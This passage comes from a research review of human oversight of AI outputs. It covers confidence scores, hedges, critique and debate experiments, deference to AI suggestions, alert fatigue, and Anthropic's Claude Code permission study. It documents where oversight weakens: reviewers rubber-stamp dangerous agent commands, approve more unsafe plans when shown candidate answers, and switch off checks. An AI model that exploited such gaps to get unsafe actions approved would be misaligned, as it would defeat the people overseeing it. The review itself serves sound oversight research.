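Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance. Average time per statement fell only from 48 seconds without AI predictions to 45 seconds with them, so much of the 40% difference may come from people moving effort to the uncertain statements, which is what a dissent report is supposed to achieve. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the reduced effort made participants' own information only slightly less accurate.

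In a second stage, 2,000 people worked under five different policies. The last row of the table is a calculation for comparison.

| Policy | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI predictions | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the AI's exact probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three probabilities (24%, 57% or 81%) | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
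| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | none |

If people have to decide every case, these results support showing the AI's confidence on every case. Hiding it only when the AI is confident would remove the most useful predictions. A simple three-level display worked as well as exact figures, so reviewers may not need much precision.

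Showing all the scores has a mathematical justification. Let *V*(*x*) be the share of statements that people judge correctly when the AI gives a probability of *x*. If a display replaces several scores with their average, people's accuracy changes from the average of *V* over those scores to *V* at the average score. In this experiment *V* was approximately convex, meaning that its graph curved upwards, and for a convex function the average of *V* is at least as high as *V* at the average score. The argument fails if confident predictions make people stop making an effort. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which people put in so much less effort with a more precise AI that a less precise one led to better results.

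If the AI is allowed to decide some cases alone, showing reviewers its confidence on the rest makes little difference. Doing so added only 0.2 percentage points here, which was not statistically significant. The AI had already decided the statements on which its predictions were most informative.

This last arrangement more than halves the human time, but its drawback for safety work is that nobody reviews the AI's confident mistakes, which are the hardest to catch by any other means. The accuracy benefit of human review may also be shrinking. In a 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol in place of GPT-4o, the best combination of people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate on this task than the AI alone.

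### Hedges on the right and wrong answers

A hedge works well if it appears on wrong answers and can do harm if it doesn't. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested this with recorded games in which a person describes a puzzle piece and GPT-4.1 picks one of 24 similar pieces. The 210 participants took the role of the person describing the piece, read the AI's message, and said whether they would accept its choice or step in, for example by asking it to explain.

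The groups saw different versions of the same turns. In one version, the researchers added expressions of doubt to about half of the wrong choices and to none of the right ones. In another, they added the same wording wherever the model's separately measured uncertainty passed a fixed level.

| What participants saw | Right choices accepted | Wrong choices accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
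| Original message plus a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges on wrong choices only | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message plus a view of the AI's board | 65% | 30% |

With the original message, participants could not tell right choices from wrong ones at all. The precise description expressed no doubt but still helped a good deal, because participants could compare it with what they had asked for. Hedges on wrong choices helped further, and participants then did about as well as people who could see the board. But the researchers had to know which choices were wrong to place those hedges, so this result is a best case that no real system can count on reaching.

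Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty lowered acceptance of both right and wrong choices. The gap between the two acceptance rates was 10 points, compared with about 21 for the description alone, though this difference was not statistically significant. The hedges contained almost no information, because 69% of the choices they marked were wrong, compared with about 64% of all choices. Even so, where the model hedged on a right choice, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%.

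Poelitz and colleagues used early, difficult turns, on which the model's uncertainty separated right choices from wrong ones no better than chance, although it did better than chance across all the recorded games. A system with more informative uncertainty would be better at hedging when it was wrong. Readers cannot tell the two kinds of system apart by their wording, since both use the same sentences.

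In an earlier experiment, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) compared confident answers with hedged ones, which began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". Poelitz and colleagues write that hedging reduced acceptance without improving accuracy, while Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) write in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* that it reduced reliance on wrong answers. They add that an impersonal phrase such as "there is an uncertainty" worked less well. Both accounts can be true only if people also rejected more right answers, so it is safer to rely on the puzzle experiment, which reports the rates for right and wrong answers separately.

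### Longer explanations

People also infer confidence from features unrelated to it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 301 people read a language model's explanation of its answer and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old.

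The models' internal confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one in 75% to 78% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. For the confidence of participants who read the models' ordinary explanations, the figure was 59% to 60%, so most of the models' information about their own reliability did not reach them.

Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the explanations and how much doubt they expressed. For GPT-3.5's answers, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version had about nine words and gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Participants were most confident after long explanations and least confident after the nine-word version. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (54%) than with the nine-word version (57%). A dissent report that argues at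 length for the main answer and gives the minority view one line could likewise make readers favour the main answer.

Participants distinguished right answers from wrong ones better when the wording of the explanations matched the model's internal confidence than when they read the ordinary explanations. The researchers simulated this matching after the experiment by keeping only the responses to explanations whose wording fitted that confidence. But on the multiple-choice questions, where participants also chose an answer themselves, their choices were no more accurate.

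### Expert players and confidence scores

Most of these participants knew little about the subject, but *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with AI agents. On bonus questions, a team first agreed on its own answer. It then saw answers from two agents, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer.

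The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%, compared with 59.4% for an agent picked at random. But confidence scores contributed little to this result. They poorly predicted whether a team would switch to an agent's answer, and an observer who coded the teams' reasons from video found that teams cited confidence in only 2.2% of decisions. Those decisions were right 52.3% of the time, compared with 92.4% for decisions in which teams cited their own knowledge.

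The players were sensible to ignore the scores, because when people and agents disagreed, picking the answer with the higher stated confidence did little better than chance. Different people had built the agents, so 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from another. In one case, an agent gave the wrong chemical element with 93% confidence while the other gave the right one with 87%. A dissent report that shows scores from several models side by side will have this problem unless its developer first converts the scores to a common scale.

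The reason players gave most often for a decision was that the agents agreed, and Gor and colleagues report that every such decision was right. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teams with a right answer gave it up more than 10% of the time when both agents agreed on a wrong one. The percentages for each reason are also based on players' own explanations, which may not be what caused their choices, and the figure for confidence is based on few decisions.

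### Whether the reviewer needs outside knowledge

These results may be mixed because uncertainty helps only when reviewers know something the AI does not, or can check its answer. The multiple-choice experiment by Steyvers and colleagues supports this explanation. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Readers who know that an answer is doubtful still don't know which of the other three options is correct, and the model had already picked the one it rated most likely.

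Poelitz and colleagues describe a similar result from 2020. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that confidence scores made people accept confident recommendations more often than unconfident ones, but did not improve decisions, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. The fact-checkers' results are consistent with this explanation, since they could search the web and improved on the AI specifically in the cases where it was unsure.

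The dot experiment is a clear exception. Participants had no knowledge of their own and nothing to check, yet they became much better at identifying wrong claims. However, they only had to say whether the AI was wrong, which is easier than replacing a wrong answer with the right one. A good confidence score can therefore help an uninformed reviewer who is allowed to send an answer back or pass it to someone else, provided some scores fall below the threshold for rejection. The score isn't enough for a reviewer who has to supply the right answer.

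Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, looked more closely at the role of checking. They gave 80 people logic questions from a law school admission test, along with an AI system's answers, 60% of which were right. People who saw only the answers scored 48.5%. Adding the AI's probability for every option made no real difference (47.0%), but adding its written explanation raised the score to 72.5%. Participants with explanations followed more of the right answers and corrected more of the wrong ones (47.5% compared with 27.5%).

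This seems to contradict the finding that long explanations raise confidence without improving judgement. The types of question used may explain the difference. A logic question contains everything needed to solve it, so a careful reader can test each step of an explanation. Many of Steyvers and colleagues' questions require specialist knowledge, and someone who lacks it can judge only how convincing the explanation sounds. The newer model in the logic experiment may also have written better explanations.

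The pattern did not hold for visual puzzles, which also contain everything needed to solve them. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, with 100 people, neither explanations nor probabilities significantly improved accuracy over the AI's answer alone. A verbal description of shapes may be harder to check than a logical argument. Both experiments also had only 20 people in each group, so they could have missed moderate effects.

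Access to the evidence may matter more than any explanation of an AI system's uncertainty. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people judged an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims. Everyone saw a certainty score and could open the two documents behind each verdict. They used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. Telling some participants why the system was uncertain, for instance because its sources conflicted, made no significant difference.

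Participants said they had relied on the documents in 68% of decisions and on the certainty score in 31%. Warren and colleagues did not include a group without documents, so they cannot show that the documents caused the good results. But 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, which shows that people will check evidence when it is one click away.

The way an AI system's uncertainty is displayed can affect whether people check its answers. Villavicencio and colleagues had 192 people answer difficult medical questions with an AI system that was right half the time. Participants could search the web and follow links. Some saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some a score for each step of the reasoning, and some uncertain words highlighted in red. None of these displays reliably improved participants' accuracy. Highlighted words made people agree with the AI more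 often. Scores for each step led people to search less often and open fewer links, perhaps because seeing the AI's uncertainty in detail felt like checking the answer.

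## Trials of critique, debate and assisted review for overseeing AI

A reviewer who sees only a score or a hedge learns that an answer may be wrong but not why. Finding the flaw is hardest when the reviewer could not easily have produced the answer, as when a programmer checks AI-written code that uses an unfamiliar library. Researchers call supervising such work scalable oversight, and two of their main proposals for it are organised forms of dissent. In critique, a model lists the flaws in an answer. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person judges. The models are usually assigned to dissent, like a devil's advocate in a meeting, so only the content of their arguments can help the reviewer.

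### Critiques of code and exam answers

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT. Programmers inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one. They then ranked critiques of the altered code, and the model learned to write the kind they preferred. Because the programmers knew where the bugs were, they could tell whether a critique identified the problem or only sounded good.

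CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than paid reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Reviewers who started from its critique, and could edit or delete its comments, wrote more comprehensive reviews than those who worked alone. But they caught only about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, so their main contribution was to filter its comments. Invented bugs and trivial objections were most common in CriticGPT's critiques, less common in those people wrote with its help, and least common in those people wrote alone. Longer critiques listed more real bugs but also more invented ones.

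Another test used ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, people who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that it was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. The critic was probably pointing people to real errors, but the comparison exaggerates how much the critiques helped, because the critic had selected the answers in the first group and a persuasive false complaint would also lower a rating.

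Newer models still invent flaws. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) describes AI reviewers of scientific papers that made confident, specific criticisms of figures, although they had received only the text. These are individual cases, so they don't show how often AI reviewers do this. Anyone with the paper can refute such a criticism by looking at the figure, but a human reviewer who trusts the AI may not look.

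If a critique is hard to judge, another option is to have the model criticise it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, using Chinese exam questions in mathematics and English that were too hard for most of their 32 participants. Two versions of the Qwen2.5 model supplied the answers and critiques.

| What people read before answering | Mathematics, smaller model | Mathematics, larger model | English, smaller model |
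|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 44% | 44% | 34% |
| Two AI answers | 53% | 69% | 59% |
| The answers and two critiques of them | 56% | 70% | 67% |
| All of these and two critiques of the critiques | 55% | 66% | 64% |
| The AI's own answers, for comparison | 46% | 63% | 52% |

People did better than the model whose answers they read, so they were not simply copying it, but most of their improvement came from reading those answers. Critiques added two to eight percentage points, and a second layer of critiques reduced that gain each time. On tests of about 64 questions, these changes equal one to five questions, so they are weak evidence for the effect of either layer.

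### Debates with human judges

Proponents of debate hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which researchers assign a single adviser an answer to argue for, and that answer is wrong half the time.

Early results depended on how debaters used evidence. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges answered questions about a story that only the debaters could read in full. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after consulting one person. When AI systems took these roles, judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consulting one system, so debate had no advantage. The AI debaters quoted less than half as much of the story as people did, and 35% of what they quoted repeated earlier quotations.

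*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on 68 people with strong prior beliefs, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical of them. Participants judged claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block viruses less effectively than surgical masks, before and after questioning one or two GPT-4o advisers that cited sources.

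Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy fell slightly after consultancy, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate helped both groups by about seven points. It was also less likely than consultancy to lead people to abandon a correct answer. Among participants with mainstream views, this happened in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies.

But the poor result for consultancy depends on how often the adviser was wrong. Judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the adviser argued for the right answer, according to a calculation from the paper's figures. It fell from 61% to 37% when the adviser argued for the wrong one. If people reacted the same way to an adviser that was right 70% of the time, they would score about 70%, the same as after a debate. With a more accurate adviser, they would score higher after consultancy than after debate. Debate is therefore most useful when the adviser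 is often wrong or may be dishonest.

A newer trial had similar results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had 507 people judge claims about ten scientific and technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half began with a false general belief about their subject. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who had a single adviser.

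The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The groups' final scores differ by nine points, which could easily be chance with about 100 people in each of the five conditions. Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when Carro and colleagues combined the confidence-weighted votes of several people who had read the same debate, instead of relying on one judge. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy.

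Carro and colleagues also gave AI judges the same pairs of claims. Before seeing any debate, GPT-5.2 was right 85% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 93%. Someone who asked either model would have done far better than the people who read a debate. But asking a model works only if it has the correct answer and reports it honestly, and debate is meant for situations where people can't rely on that.

### Deferring to the AI

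A person working with an AI can also answer the questions they know and accept the AI's answers to the rest. Suppose the person knows 40 of 100 answers, and the AI is right on 70% of those questions and 70% of the others. Together they get 40 + 42 = 82 right, which can easily be more than either would score alone. But the person has corrected the AI only on questions they could already answer, and has accepted all 18 of its errors on the other 60.

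Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, suspect that this strategy explains much of an influential 2022 result, in which Bowman and colleagues reported that people who chatted with a language model answered hard questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on a test of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer and 5.6 before giving a wrong one. They did best on questions they did not discuss with the model at all. If people had been exposing the model's mistakes by cross-examining it, longer conversations should have led to more right answers.

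This evidence is indirect, because people may also talk longer about harder questions. The strategy can't explain the success on the study's second test, which asked about long stories that participants didn't have time to finish. On that test, conversation length was unrelated to accuracy.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. In the first, 192 people chatted with GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time on its own. People who only chatted with it scored 69%. Those who also saw its arguments for both possible answers scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

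In the second experiment, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answer to each of 48 questions and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions for checking its answer. Those with suggestions scored 73% and those without scored 74%, while someone who accepted every answer would have scored 75%. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after their research. Many treated finding no evidence against an answer as support for it. Experts thought only 39% of the suggestions on questions GPT-4 got wrong were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

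### Candidate answers and subtasks

If people tend to settle on the first answer they see, showing them several might help. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) with 122 questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence, ranging from finding facts to detecting deception. GPT-5-mini answered 37.7% correctly and unaided people 28.4%. People who saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, answered 38.3% correctly.

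Most of this improvement came from accepting correct suggestions. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller rise was not statistically significant. People tended to favor the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

In another condition, GPT-5-mini split each question into subtasks and gave people mainly those for which it had low confidence. The results did not show the same asymmetry. Subtasks helped with questions that divide into independent parts but made no difference to detecting deception. In the deception task, the model had created subtasks about the topic of a conversation, such as gardening, but none about whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously.

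A larger follow-up had less encouraging results for both methods. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including possibly unsafe plans by AI agents. They combined three people's votes on each item. Without help, people were right on 62.5% of the items and Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. On 12.7% of all items, people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so people had a good deal to add to Sonnet's judgements.

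Much of that contribution disappeared when people saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet. Their accuracy on items Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Per 1,000 items, they corrected about 56 fewer of Sonnet's errors and gave about 48 more right answers on items Sonnet got right. These changes nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy, at 61.7%, did not show the loss of corrections. With subtasks from Gemini, overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

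When the AI's first choice was wrong, the right answer was sometimes still on the list of three. In such cases on one lie-detection test, people who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time, although they could not see which answer the AI preferred. Choosing at random would have worked better, so the wrong answers must have been more convincing. On one set of questions, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

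The results for unsafe plans are particularly worrying for oversight. People's accuracy on detailed unsafe plans fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks. Their accuracy on safe plans rose, as they were more willing to approve plans of either kind. Shi and colleagues treat all these comparisons as observational, so differences between the groups of raters may explain part of the change.

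### Noticing an error and acting on it

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) recorded whether people missed an AI error or noticed it and did nothing, a difference that their final answers alone would not show. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 educational videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, rated how much they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The analysis covered 26 AI scores that the researchers had changed by at least two points.

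The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the AI's correct scores. They noticed larger errors more often, catching 29% of those that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. But they changed their own scores only 21% of the time after a planted error and 17% after a correct score.

Dong and colleagues conclude that people often recognise a bad AI output without acting on it. In this experiment, though, experts were often right to keep their own scores when the AI's score was a planted error. Only 17% of the revisions on those items moved towards the planted score and away from the right one. Reluctance to revise a score does more harm when the AI is right and the expert is wrong.

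In ordinary review, by contrast, an AI system's output usually takes effect unless someone rejects it, so a reviewer who privately disagrees but approves the output prevents nothing. A team could act on such doubts by sending every disagreement to a second reviewer. If 10% of the AI's scores were wrong and experts behaved as they did here, the second reviewer would receive 134 of every 1,000 scores, including 44 of the 100 wrong ones, and the other 56 errors would still take effect.

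Seeing the AI's unaltered scores and reasons may have helped the experts a little. Their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points, but they were scoring the videos for a second time and there was no control group. The person who set the reference scores had also seen the AI's comments. Measured against the experts' own first scores, the improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10 points.

In one case, the AI found an error that all 12 experts had missed in a biology video, which placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of the cell cycle. One expert admitted not knowing enough to judge. The AI named the mistake in its objection, so a reviewer could confirm it in a textbook without trusting the AI.

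### Checkable evidence and bare verdicts

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) directly compared evidence with verdicts in *Human-AI Complementarity*. In this Google DeepMind study, people judged the accuracy of sentences written by Gemini, and different groups saw different parts of an AI fact-checker's work. The main analysis used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence. The fact-checker was right on 60.5% of them, and unaided people were right on 69.3%.

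Only the display of search results and quotations from web pages, without the fact-checker's reasoning or verdict, significantly improved on unaided accuracy, raising it to 73.3%. When people also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict, they reached 84% to 86% accuracy on sentences it had judged correctly, but they did significantly worse than unaided people on those it had judged wrongly. Search results without selected quotations made no clear difference.

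Jain and colleagues also tested a one-round debate, which showed people a full case for "accurate" beside a full case for "inaccurate". The debate did not cause the over-reliance that a single case did, but it also did not improve accuracy, whether the fact-checker was right or wrong. Participants may have ignored both cases.

The next table compares these quotations with other aids. It shows the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, when the AI was right and when it was wrong. The single adviser counts as right when it argued for the right answer.

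| Aid | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Quotations and search results (Jain and colleagues) | +8.0 | +2.5 (not significant) |
| Two likeliest answers (Xu and colleagues) | +17.4 | +5.3 (not significant) |
| Up to three candidate answers (Shi and colleagues) | +7.3 | −16.1 |
| Subtasks, many already filled in (Shi and colleagues) | +11.5 | −14.4 |
| One adviser arguing for an assigned answer (Rahman and colleagues) | +22.0 | −23.5 |

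The tasks differ too much to rank the aids exactly, but every aid helped when the AI was right, and the three that caused large losses in accuracy all showed people an answer that could be wrong. Showing people the two most likely answers did not cause such losses, perhaps because unaided people got so few of those questions right that their accuracy could not fall much. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the general risk that a rater "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer will always defer to it.

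To help, evidence may also have to come before the verdict. The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers could search the whole web, but they already knew what GPT-4 had concluded, and their searches mostly reassured them. Jain and colleagues' participants saw the quotations without knowing which way the fact-checker leaned. No trial in this section varied only the order, so the freelancers' harder questions could also explain the difference.

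*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which a person accepts a model's claim only after it passes checks that the person carries out. The model's arguments alone are not grounds for acceptance. If each check would let a false claim through 20% of the time, and the checks fail independently, three checks would let it through 0.8% of the time. The guarantee also depends on how often people carry out a check incorrectly, and anyone applying the rule has to supply both rates for their own setting.

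In the most accurate arrangement in Jain and colleagues' study, the AI fact-checker decided the sentences on which it was confident, and a majority vote of people who had quotations decided the rest. This was right on 91.3% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% when the people had no quotations.

In a later round, raters from the same pool had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer improved their judgements, and the full display with verdicts and confidence made those judgements significantly worse. A team that gives reviewers such an aid would need to keep testing how they perform without it.

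## Field studies of warnings and disagreement in daily work

Working reviewers get far more practice than participants in experiments such as Google DeepMind's, and they review different material. In many of the experiments, the AI was wrong in a quarter to a half of cases, whereas most outputs in ordinary work are right. Most warnings in ordinary work are therefore false alarms, and reviewers get new warnings every day.

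### How many flags are real

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs a day and 2% of them are wrong. A dissent report flags 90% of the wrong outputs but also 20% of the good ones. Only 18 of its 214 flags are correct, or about one in twelve. In an experiment where a quarter of the outputs were wrong, the same rates would make 60% of the flags correct.

| Per 1,000 outputs | 2% wrong | 25% wrong |
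|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs flagged | 18 of 20 | 225 of 250 |
| Good outputs flagged | 196 of 980 | 150 of 750 |
| Share of flags that are real | 8% | 60% |
| Wrong outputs among those without a flag | 2 of 786 | 25 of 625 |

The flags are still very informative. In the 2% case, a flagged output is 33 times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one, and its 8% chance of error is above the 4.5% at which a check saved time in Lijo's example. But at five minutes each, 214 checks take nearly 18 hours, more than two people can do in a working day.

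A perfect reviewer would dismiss 196 of the 214 flags, or 92%. A careless reviewer who dismissed 92% of them at random would catch one or two of the 18 flagged errors. Both reviewers have the same dismissal rate, so that rate cannot show whether anyone is reading the flags.

### Drug warnings in hospitals

Hospitals have a lot of experience with this problem because their prescribing software warns doctors when, for example, a new drug may interact badly with one the patient already takes. The doctor can change the prescription or override the warning, which means dismissing it and carrying on, so a bad override leaves an error uncorrected.

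O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies of drug-interaction warnings. They estimate that clinicians override 79.8% of these warnings, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. The rate of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, so no single figure describes how many overrides were justified. The most common reasons clinicians gave were remarks such as "Will monitor", which reveal little. Only five of the studies measured what happened to patients.

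Doctors are right to override many of these warnings. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, researchers checked the medical records behind 382 warnings and judged only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant, close to the one in twelve in the example. They chose 20 drugs whose warnings doctors often overrode, so the relevant share among all warnings may be higher.

But staff can miss important warnings among the others. Software in two Saudi hospitals produced 323 warnings for every 100 inpatient drug orders, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. Staff overrode 95% of the warnings, and wrong overrides were most common for warnings about drug allergies, which can be fatal.

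People usually attribute such results to alert fatigue, in which clinicians who receive too many irrelevant warnings start ignoring relevant ones too. This is plausible, but researchers have seldom tested it properly. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews. Only one defined alert fatigue in a measurable way, and only three reported how many overrides were inappropriate.

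Ray and colleagues point out that if fatigue were the cause, clinicians should override every type of warning at a similar rate. In one study they describe, drug-interaction warnings had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest overall override rate. Doctors may have underestimated the danger of these interactions, in which case describing the severity more clearly would help more than reducing the number of warnings. Ray and colleagues recommend measuring fatigue as a lasting drop in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

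Some evidence suggests that clinicians become less likely to accept warnings as more appear within a single visit. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites research in which acceptance fell by about 30% with each additional warning. At that rate, clinicians would accept the fifth warning about a quarter as often as the first. However, patients who set off five warnings may have complicated illnesses that their doctors already know well, so part of the decline could reflect good judgement.

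### Showing fewer warnings

A warning system can help even when people often override its warnings. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a US government evidence review, found moderately strong evidence that prescribing software with such warnings reduces medication errors. It found evidence of similar strength that improved or better-targeted versions reduce both errors and harm from drugs.

A randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units tested limiting doctors' warnings to drug combinations considered high-risk. Patients received 12% fewer of those combinations, according to AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Tailored Computerized Decision Support Systems Improve Outcomes for ICU Patients, Study Suggests* (2024) adds that doctors monitored patients better when they could not avoid a risky combination, and that patients spent less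 time in intensive care. The trial is much better evidence than an override rate because it measured the drugs patients received.

The intensive care units could drop the other warnings fairly safely because they had a list of the dangerous combinations. Making an AI dissent report stricter will usually remove some true flags. In the 1,000-output example, a stricter report might flag 14 of the 20 errors and only 5% of the good outputs. It would then raise 63 flags a day instead of 214, and 22% of the 63 would be true. Because the stricter report contains 14 true flags instead of 18, reviewers would catch more errors only if they acted on true flags more than about 1.3 times as often as before. The Dutch result suggests that this is possible, but a team would have to measure it.

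The wording of a warning also affects whether people act on it. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a field experiment by Ben-David and colleagues with an app that warned bank customers when they were about to overdraw their accounts. Many customers did nothing, although acting would have saved them a fee. Customers responded more often to simpler messages.

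### Permission requests from AI agents

Some of the most direct evidence on AI oversight comes from programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In its manual mode, the agent asks for permission before actions such as running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate could be correct, just as a high override rate in a hospital could be.

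Anthropic tested whether people would refuse dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The testers refused only six commands that the automated check allowed. Blocking every command that either the testers or the check refused would have stopped 943, so human review would have added about half a percentage point to the share blocked. Anthropic does not say how many harmless commands the check would have blocked, which matters because a check that blocked everything would score 100%.

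The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop looks like the fall in appropriate responses that Ray and colleagues want researchers to measure, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Those who reached 50 requests may have been clicking faster from the start.

The testers also risked less than programmers working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The automated check also did better in Anthropic's data from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, so the two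 groups may have differed in other ways.

Frequent requests can also lead people to turn off oversight. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions now begin with the checks off.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval. Plans come up less often than permission requests, and programmers can compare them with what they wanted. Some rejections surely reflect taste rather than errors, but people evidently push back when they have something substantial to judge.

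With the automated check on, safe actions go ahead without a request for user approval. If the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to manual approval. Users therefore get requests mainly when the agent and the check disagree, which is close to a dissent report. It is still unknown whether users read these rarer requests more carefully. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

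### Loan evaluators who overrule an algorithm

Drug warnings and permission requests are meant to make a person stop and look, while research in lending has studied people who form their own view of a case and disagree with the algorithm. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment in which human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. The evaluators had either limited or rich information about the applicant, and either saw the algorithm's rationale or did not. In all four conditions, the evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either alone.

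Tian Lu, one of the researchers, explains in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the algorithm was already highly accurate. The gains came from a fairly small number of cases in which evaluators corrected its mistakes. Evaluators who disagreed too often made decisions worse, as one would expect, because after the few obvious mistakes are corrected, most further overrides replace correct recommendations.

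Wang and colleagues also studied what led people to disagree with the algorithm at the right time. Differences between how evaluators and the algorithm made decisions led to more disagreement but did not improve the results. Results improved when evaluators noticed self-contradiction, where the algorithm's own signals seemed inconsistent. For example, it might recommend rejecting an applicant while highlighting a steady income and a clean repayment record. Seeing the rationale made evaluators' overrides more selective without making them disagree much more often. A good dissent report should have the same effect, which few of the laboratory displays achieved.

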